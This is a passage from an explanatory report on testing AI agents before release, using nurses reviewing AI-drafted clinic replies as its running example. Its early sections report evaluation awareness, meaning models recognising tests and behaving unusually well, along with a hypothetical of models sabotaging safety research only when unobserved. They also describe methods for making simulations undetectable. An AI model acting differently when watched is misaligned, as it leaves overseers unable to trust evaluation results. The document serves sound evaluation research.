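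The internal signal also barely predicted which answers would mention a test. Some of the signal may reflect style, because real chats and test questions differ in many ways besides their purpose. Even so, testers shouldn't assume that a model mistook the simulation for real use just because it didn't mention a test.

### Reports on recent models

*Evaluation Awareness* describes a similar gap between a model's internal suspicions and its output. It summarises Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a developer's report on a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's analysis of internal activity suggested that the model privately considered it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. Counted by individual turns, the suspicion appeared only internally in 6.5% and only in the model's output in 0.8%. Together with other evidence, Anthropic considered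 this low enough to conclude that it had a reasonably full picture of the model's behaviour.

Other results have been harder to interpret. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic chose not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime because the model's responses often identified them as tests. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment for much the same reason.

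OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, never went beyond its authorised target in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards. The difference could be a real improvement, or Astra could have recognised the test more often. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings and that readers should consider it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

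Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra and wrote that, because the model recognised tests more often, low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment" (quoted in Transformer).

The evidence that models recognise tests is stronger than the evidence that recognising a test changes their behaviour. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model would "generally behave unusually well" after noticing a test, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. This suggests that recognition affects behaviour, but the most contrived scenarios may also be the ones where the right answer is most obvious. Heidari and colleagues artificially strengthened models' internal signal of being tested, which made the models write more about tests, but did not measure whether they behaved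 better.

Whether an agent recognizes a test doesn't always matter, either. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked a target after Anthropic had added signs that it was real. Many failures in a clinic come from missing information or poor judgement. An agent can't work out that a patient takes warfarin just from knowing it is in a test, though it might look for a second source before it answers. As with the nurses, a test is probably more likely to overstate how careful an agent is than how much it knows.

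### Real users and real records

A simulated workplace with real practitioners ought to be harder to recognise as a test than a benchmark, because nurses, for example, write as they do at work instead of asking exam questions. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by giving the same agent the same tasks with real and simulated users and comparing how often it suspects a test. The closest evidence comes from simulations in which language models play the users.

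In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separate clues that a model is being tested into those in the environment, such as a fake-looking reply from a software tool, and those in the task itself. Their team at the UK AI Security Institute summarised tasks from records of its own staff using Claude Code, a programming agent. They then reran the tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulating both the user and the software, and closely copied the real product's tools and instructions.

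The models then read one real and one simulated session and picked the one that looked more like a test. Most did worse than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. So even without human users, a simulation can hide most of the clues in the environment that it is a test, at least from models of that generation.

The tasks were harder to disguise. When Souly and colleagues used the same simulation to give models a chance to sabotage safety research, the models could tell those sessions from real ones, often because the situation was unusually sensitive. The researchers found no sabotage, but they acknowledge that a model might attempt it only when confident it would not be caught.

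Ordinary clinic questions about ibuprofen or back pain look the same in a test as in real work, which helps keep the test from being obvious. Six potentially fatal drug combinations in one morning would look odd to both the nurse and the agent, so planting errors sparingly makes both less likely to suspect a test.

Realistic records also make a simulation harder to detect. Williams and colleagues simulated software tools for a coding agent and had GPT-5.4 guess which of two endings to a session was real. When the simulator had no extra information, GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated ending for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The clinic's copy of the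 pharmacy system should likewise reproduce the real one's delays and occasional faults.

Developers can run a similar check on their own simulation by mixing its transcripts with transcripts from shadow mode, removing the patients' details, and asking the model which ones come from a test. The real transcripts are essential for comparison because GPT-5.2 labelled about one in 19 real conversations as a test. A good result would still cover only clues that the model can use when asked, but the check is an easy way to find the worst clues, such as a patient called "Test Patient 4".

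### Making a test more like an ordinary day

**Long sessions** give people time to stop performing for the observer. In a study of outpatient clinics reviewed by McCambridge and colleagues, patients reported 13% better care when researchers began sitting in, but the improvement disappeared after 10 to 15 consultations. *Out of sight, out of mind* (Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski, 2020) also found that being observed affected hand washing only for a limited time. The doctors in the mock ward saw only six patients each, so they may have finished before the effect wore off. A nurse with a queue of forty messages would have more time to get used to being observed, although she would still know that the patients were invented. Testers could analyse the later messages separately.

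Planting errors at a low rate deals with the prevalence effect, but it is slow. Evans and colleagues needed nine months to collect one reading of each of their 100 cases. A developer could instead plant errors in one draft in ten for some nurses and one in fifty for others. If the second group catches a clearly smaller share, the catch rate in live use is probably lower still.

Testers should also avoid telling nurses during the session whether they caught an error. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also produced more false alarms. A simulation with many errors and immediate feedback would recreate those conditions and make nurses more alert than they will be at work.

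**Unannounced tests** preserve surprise if nobody recognises them. None of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted mammogram as a test. Undercover hygiene auditors in hospitals have been harder to hide. In *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation*, an infection specialist describes a nurse going into a room to warn colleagues that auditors had arrived. Student auditors went unrecognised for about a month. An invented message in an inbox is easier to disguise than a stranger in a corridor, but nurses talk to each other. A nurse who discovers one invented patient may also start looking for others.

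Unobtrusive logging at least removes the visible observer. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports that staff in a Brazilian intensive care unit cleaned their hands on 40.3% of occasions when only an electronic system was recording, compared with 65–71% in a period when a person was also watching. The 40.3% figure covers nights as well as days, so part of the gap may come from different staff and workloads. Cameras seem to be a reasonable compromise when testers need to see people's actions. The meta-analysis *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research* estimates that about 15% of participants change their behaviour on camera.

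**Comparison with live records** can show how large the observer effect is, though it doesn't prevent it. In an invented example, nurses in a simulation open the chart for 90% of drafts. They catch 80% of errors when they open it and 10% when they don't, so they catch 73% overall. If the clinic's logs show that nurses open the chart for only 50% of messages in normal work, they would catch 45% at the same rates. This calculation assumes that nurses read an opened chart as carefully at work as in the test, and logs from before release would come from work without the agent. But 45% is probably a better forecast than 73%, and most clinics' software already records when someone opens a chart.

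### What to tell participants

Several of these remedies keep something from the people in the test, but researchers can still get their consent. In the study by Evans and colleagues, all 14 radiologists agreed in writing to take part and the hospital's ethics board gave its approval, but nobody told the radiologists which cases the researchers had inserted. The researchers kept those cases out of official reporting, and when a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on one, they revealed that it was part of the study. The radiologists still missed 30% of the cancers, so asking for consent in advance didn't make them vigilant enough to ruin the measurement.

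A clinic could do much the same by telling nurses that some patients may be invented and some drafts may be wrong, without saying when or how many. Hiding the purpose altogether, as the researchers did with the paediatricians, is harder to justify, and those doctors changed their behaviour anyway. A simulated workplace also avoids two problems with unannounced tests in a working clinic, which take time from real patients and could hurt someone if an invented prescription reached the real pharmacy.

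The test can still harm the nurses. A nurse who learns that she approved a fatal drug combination may be upset even though the patient never existed, so testers should explain the planted errors to her in person soon after the session. They should also agree beforehand that her manager won't see her individual results. Without that promise, nurses have reason to check every draft far more carefully than they normally would.

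## How many users and scenarios a test before release needs

Even a well-disguised test reveals only the failures that happen while it is running, so its size matters. Makers of medical devices face the same problem, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that they test a device with at least 15 people from each group of users. That is enough to find common problems, but a test with 15 people will nearly always miss a failure that happens once in a thousand uses, unless the testers create the situation that leads to it.

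### How device makers test with users

The FDA describes the final test, called human factors validation, in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). The manufacturer first lists the critical tasks, those where a mistake or omission could cause serious harm. People who represent the intended users then carry out every critical task with the final version of the device. If dim lighting, alarms or distractions could affect how people use it, the test should include them.

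Several recommendations keep the test from being easier than real use. The manufacturer's own employees shouldn't normally take part. Participants should get the same training as real users, then a break of an hour or even several days, because people forget some of what they learn. They shouldn't think aloud during the test, since they wouldn't at work.

The minimum of 15 applies to each distinct group of users. The FDA treats groups as distinct if they do different tasks or if their characteristics would affect how they use the device. For the clinic's agent, nurses, doctors and patients would probably count as three groups, so the test would need at least 45 people.

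Testers record every error, along with "close calls" in which someone makes a mistake but corrects it in time. They then interview the participants and look for the cause of each error or close call. There is no pass mark, such as 14 people out of 15. If a different design could reduce the risk of a serious error, the manufacturer should change the design and test the change. The FDA doesn't accept a promise to fix the problem in a later version, or extra training without evidence that it works.

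Manufacturers may discount errors that the test itself caused. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a participant doesn't check an expiry date because she doesn't expect the test materials to have expired. Discounting such errors is reasonable, but testers could easily abuse it. A nurse who sends a bad draft might sincerely say that she would have checked it for a real patient, and nobody could tell whether she was right. The FDA warns that many such explanations in a report may mean the test was too unrealistic and needs repeating.

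FDA's guidance isn't legally binding, and the current version dates from August 2026. Research Collective, a consultancy, lists the main changes as new definitions, a shorter documentation section and the removal of a report template. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) describes the core expectations as unchanged. Neither mentions a new minimum, so FDA's minimum of 15 presumably still applies. According to *What is an appropriate sample size?*, other regulators that follow the international usability standard don't specify a number.

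### What 15 users can reveal

Suppose each user has a probability p of running into a problem during the test, independently of the others. The chance that none of n users runs into it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one user does is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance that one user meets the problem | Chance that 15 users reveal it | Users needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.5% | 14 |
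| 5% | 53.7% | 59 |
| 1% | 14.0% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 2,995 |

For rare problems, the last column is roughly 3 divided by p. The formula also shows that even if 15 nurses all handle a dangerous draft correctly, as many as 18% of nurses could still plausibly get it wrong.

Someone also has to notice the problem. If each user has a 20% chance of running into it but observers recognise it only half the time, p is effectively 10%, and the chance that a test with 15 users reveals it falls to 79%.

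The FDA bases its minimum partly on a study by Faulkner (2003), in which 60 people used the same software. Faulkner repeatedly drew smaller groups from the 60 and counted how many of the known problems each group had found. Groups of five found 86% of the problems on average, but one group found only 55%. Groups of 15 found 97% on average and never less than 90%.

These are shares of the *known* problems. A problem that affects one user in 1,000 has only about a 6% chance of appearing among 60 people, so it probably wouldn't be on the list. The FDA accepts that formulas like the one above rest on unrealistic assumptions, and says validation is meant to find the causes of errors, not to measure how often they occur. Fifteen people is a reasonable minimum for that purpose, but too few to reveal much about rare failures.

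Comparing two versions of an agent takes many more people. Suppose nurses let through 10% of faulty drafts with one version and 20% with the other. Testers would need about 200 faulty drafts per version, each handled by a different nurse, to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

### Creating the rare situation on purpose

Few clinics could arrange 3,000 sessions with nurses, but they may not need that many, because a rare failure often requires several things to go wrong together. Testers can set up some of them in advance.

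Suppose 2% of messages come from patients whose medication list is dangerously out of date. The agent drafts unsafe advice for 25% of those messages, and a nurse sends 20% of the unsafe drafts. This failure then occurs in 0.02 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.001 of messages, or one in 1,000. In the table below, each session is one nurse handling one message.

| What the testers set up | Chance of the failure in each session | Sessions needed for a 95% chance |
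|---|---|---|
| Ordinary messages | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| A patient with an outdated medication list | 5% | 59 |
| The same patient, with an unsafe draft the agent wrote earlier | 20% | 14 |

This is how a test with 15 people can reveal a failure that is very rare in live use. The FDA similarly recommends including rare situations if an error in them could cause serious harm.

However, the test no longer shows how often the failure would happen. Testers have to get the other two figures elsewhere: shadow mode can show how many medication lists are out of date, and repeated runs without nurses can show how often the agent gives unsafe advice. Multiplying the three figures gives a rough forecast, although it assumes that nurses would be as careful in live use as in the test.

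Testers can also plant only the situations they think of, but they could find others by drawing scenarios at random from messages collected in shadow mode. The formula for users also applies to scenarios. If a troublesome kind of message makes up 1% of the total, 50 random scenarios have about a 39% chance of including one, and 299 have a 95% chance. A nurse would find 299 scenarios far too many, but the agent can work through them alone or with simulated users, which are cheaper than people.

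### Why 600 messages are not 600 separate tests

If 15 nurses handle 40 messages each, the test covers 600 messages. A failure with a one-in-1,000 chance of occurring on each message, independent of the others, would have a 45% chance of appearing at least once. But one nurse's messages are not independent, because people have habits.

Suppose the failure happens only to nurses who never open the chart. These nurses are one in 50, and the failure happens in one of every 20 of their messages. The overall rate is still one in 1,000, but the chance of seeing the failure in the test falls to 23%. Longer sessions would hardly help, because the group has only a 26% chance of including such a nurse at all. Testers who want to find failures like this need more nurses.

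The agent's results can vary between runs, as they did in CoworkerBench, so a test needs more than one run of each case. It also needs many different cases, because 300 runs of a case involving warfarin and ibuprofen can measure precisely how often the agent mishandles that combination, but not how it handles a rash. A sensible plan repeats every case several times and the dangerous ones many more times.

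### NIST's trial of three kinds of test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried combining tests that involve people with tests that don't in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). Each was a chatbot for planning meals, planning trips or discussing a television series without spoilers.

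Each task had three kinds of test. In model testing, an engineer entered a short script. The one for meal planning had eight prompts about a Fourth of July barbecue. In red teaming, people tried to make the chatbot break its rules, for example by recommending food the user was allergic to. In field testing, people used the chatbot in what NIST calls "pseudo-real world conditions", asking about series, meals and trips of their own choosing until they had what they needed.

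Red teaming attracted the most people. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled in an exercise open to any adult living in the United States. Red teaming finds rare failures by having people look for them, which raises p as well as n, but this also means it can't show how often those failures would occur in ordinary use.

Red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires, and seven trained annotators assessed 508 conversations from all three kinds of test. NIST's report (November 2025) gives example scores for three applications on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher scores mean a greater risk that the application is invalid or unreliable. NIST warns against comparing the applications because each did a different task.

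| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The trip planner and the television guide got their best results on the scripted test, as in many of the medical studies. The meal planner did worst on the scripted test and best with ordinary users. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) offers three possible explanations: users missed problems that annotators noticed, the model struggled with single scripted prompts, or the script didn't resemble real use.

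The detailed scores suggest that inattentive users are at most part of the explanation. Annotators also judged the field-testing conversations and scored the meal planner's basic functionality at 1.88, compared with 9.00 on the script. A developer who relied on the script might have spent time fixing problems that users would rarely encounter. But the script was very short, so this is only one possible reading.

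The television guide shows why questionnaires aren't enough. Field testers' answers about spoilers produced a risk score of 0.0, while annotators gave the same kind of session 3.26 for breaking the guide's rules. The two questions differ, because annotators also counted cases where the guide withheld information it should have given. Still, someone who hasn't seen a series may not recognise a spoiler, as a patient may not recognise bad medical advice. In one set of 741 judgements on whether a chatbot had broken its rules, annotators couldn't decide in 111 either.

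ARIA is a useful model for keeping the results of different tests separate. NIST sets the overall score to the worst of the three test results, so a good result in one kind of test can't offset a bad result in another. But the example scores draw on questionnaires from only 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, and they have no margins of error. Greenberg and colleagues leave formal validation of the scoring to later work. The pilot also used consumer tasks, with no practitioners or workplace, so it provides little evidence about how nurses would work with an agent.

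### Rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act sets conditions for real-world testing but no minimum number of users. It lets developers of certain high-risk systems run such tests before release, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. As adopted in 2024, the Act generally requires an approved plan, the participants' informed consent and a way to reverse or disregard the system's output. It limits a test to six months, with one possible extension of the same length. Such a test is closer to limited live use than to a mock clinic.

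The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* describes the original proposal, which would extend real-world testing to AI built into regulated products. The new testing provisions have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox*. The main duties for high-risk systems start later, on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* reports.

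In 2024, the UK's medicines and devices regulator launched AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with developers on medical AI that existing rules don't fit well. The first group included software that drafts the conclusions of radiology reports, a tool that uses clinical guidelines to answer questions, and a service that monitors AI after hospitals have installed it. The programme helps the regulator work out what evidence to ask for, but it is not a standard test that every product must pass.

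### When an update should trigger another test

A thorough test with practitioners takes a lot of their time. Suppose a clinic wants 15 nurses to face each of ten dangerous situations. To keep errors fairly rare, each half-day session of 40 messages includes only two of these situations. Each nurse then needs five sessions, for a total of 75 sessions, or about 300 hours, not counting the time of the people who prepare and observe the sessions. Repeating the test for monthly updates would take 3,600 hours a year, about as much as two full-time nurses work.

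Runs without nurses are much cheaper. Running each of the ten situations 300 times would give a 95% chance of revealing any error that the agent makes in at least 1% of runs. At the CoworkerBench study's costs of $0.06 to $7.54 per run, those 3,000 runs would cost between $180 and about $22,600, though answering a message should cost less than completing a simulated workday. A clinic could afford to repeat the runs after every update and bring nurses back only when something relevant to them has changed.

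The FDA uses a similar principle for modified devices. Its *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026) covers what manufacturers have needed to submit since 1 August 2026. If a company improves the algorithm in software that detects lesions in the gut without changing the user interface, a short summary of the human factors evaluation is enough. If it replaces an infusion pump's monochrome screen with a touchscreen and new menus, it needs a new validation study, which can focus on the tasks that the change affects.

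Applying the first example directly to an AI agent would be a mistake, because a new model can change the wording, length and apparent confidence of every draft even if the buttons stay the same. The FDA's 2016 definition of a user interface included all the information a device transmits to its user, so a draft arguably counts as part of the interface. But treating every new model as a new interface would require the full 300 hours each time. A more practical rule is to look at how the agent's errors have changed. The table below is an inference from the FDA's approach and the studies described earlier.

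| What has changed | Test without practitioners | Test with practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| New model or prompt, with similar errors at similar rates | Rerun all the cases | None immediately |
| The agent makes a new kind of serious error | Rerun the cases and collect examples | Show the new errors to about 15 people from each affected group |
| Errors become much rarer | Rerun the cases | Hold longer sessions with fewer planted errors |
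| New screen, warning or approval step | Check that the software works | Repeat the critical tasks it affects |
| The agent can now act without approval | Test the new actions in a copy of the live systems | Repeat the full test |
| A new group of users | Add cases typical of their work | Test about 15 people from that group |
| A new clinic | Run the agent on the clinic's own records and settings | Hold a short rehearsal on site |
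| A serious incident in live use | Recreate its cause | Test whether the fix works |

An improvement in the agent is a reason to test people again, because nurses who rarely see a bad draft may stop looking for one, as the radiologists did when cancers were rare. If the agent makes half as many errors but nurses miss twice the share of them, the same number reach patients.

None of this works if the clinic doesn't know the agent has changed. Its contract should require the supplier to announce updates and keep the old version available until the new one has passed. Rerunning a few cases every week would help catch unannounced changes. Nurses' habits can also change without an update, so the clinic should keep checking how often they open the chart before sending a draft. A clear fall in that rate would be a good reason to test again, even if the software hasn't changed.
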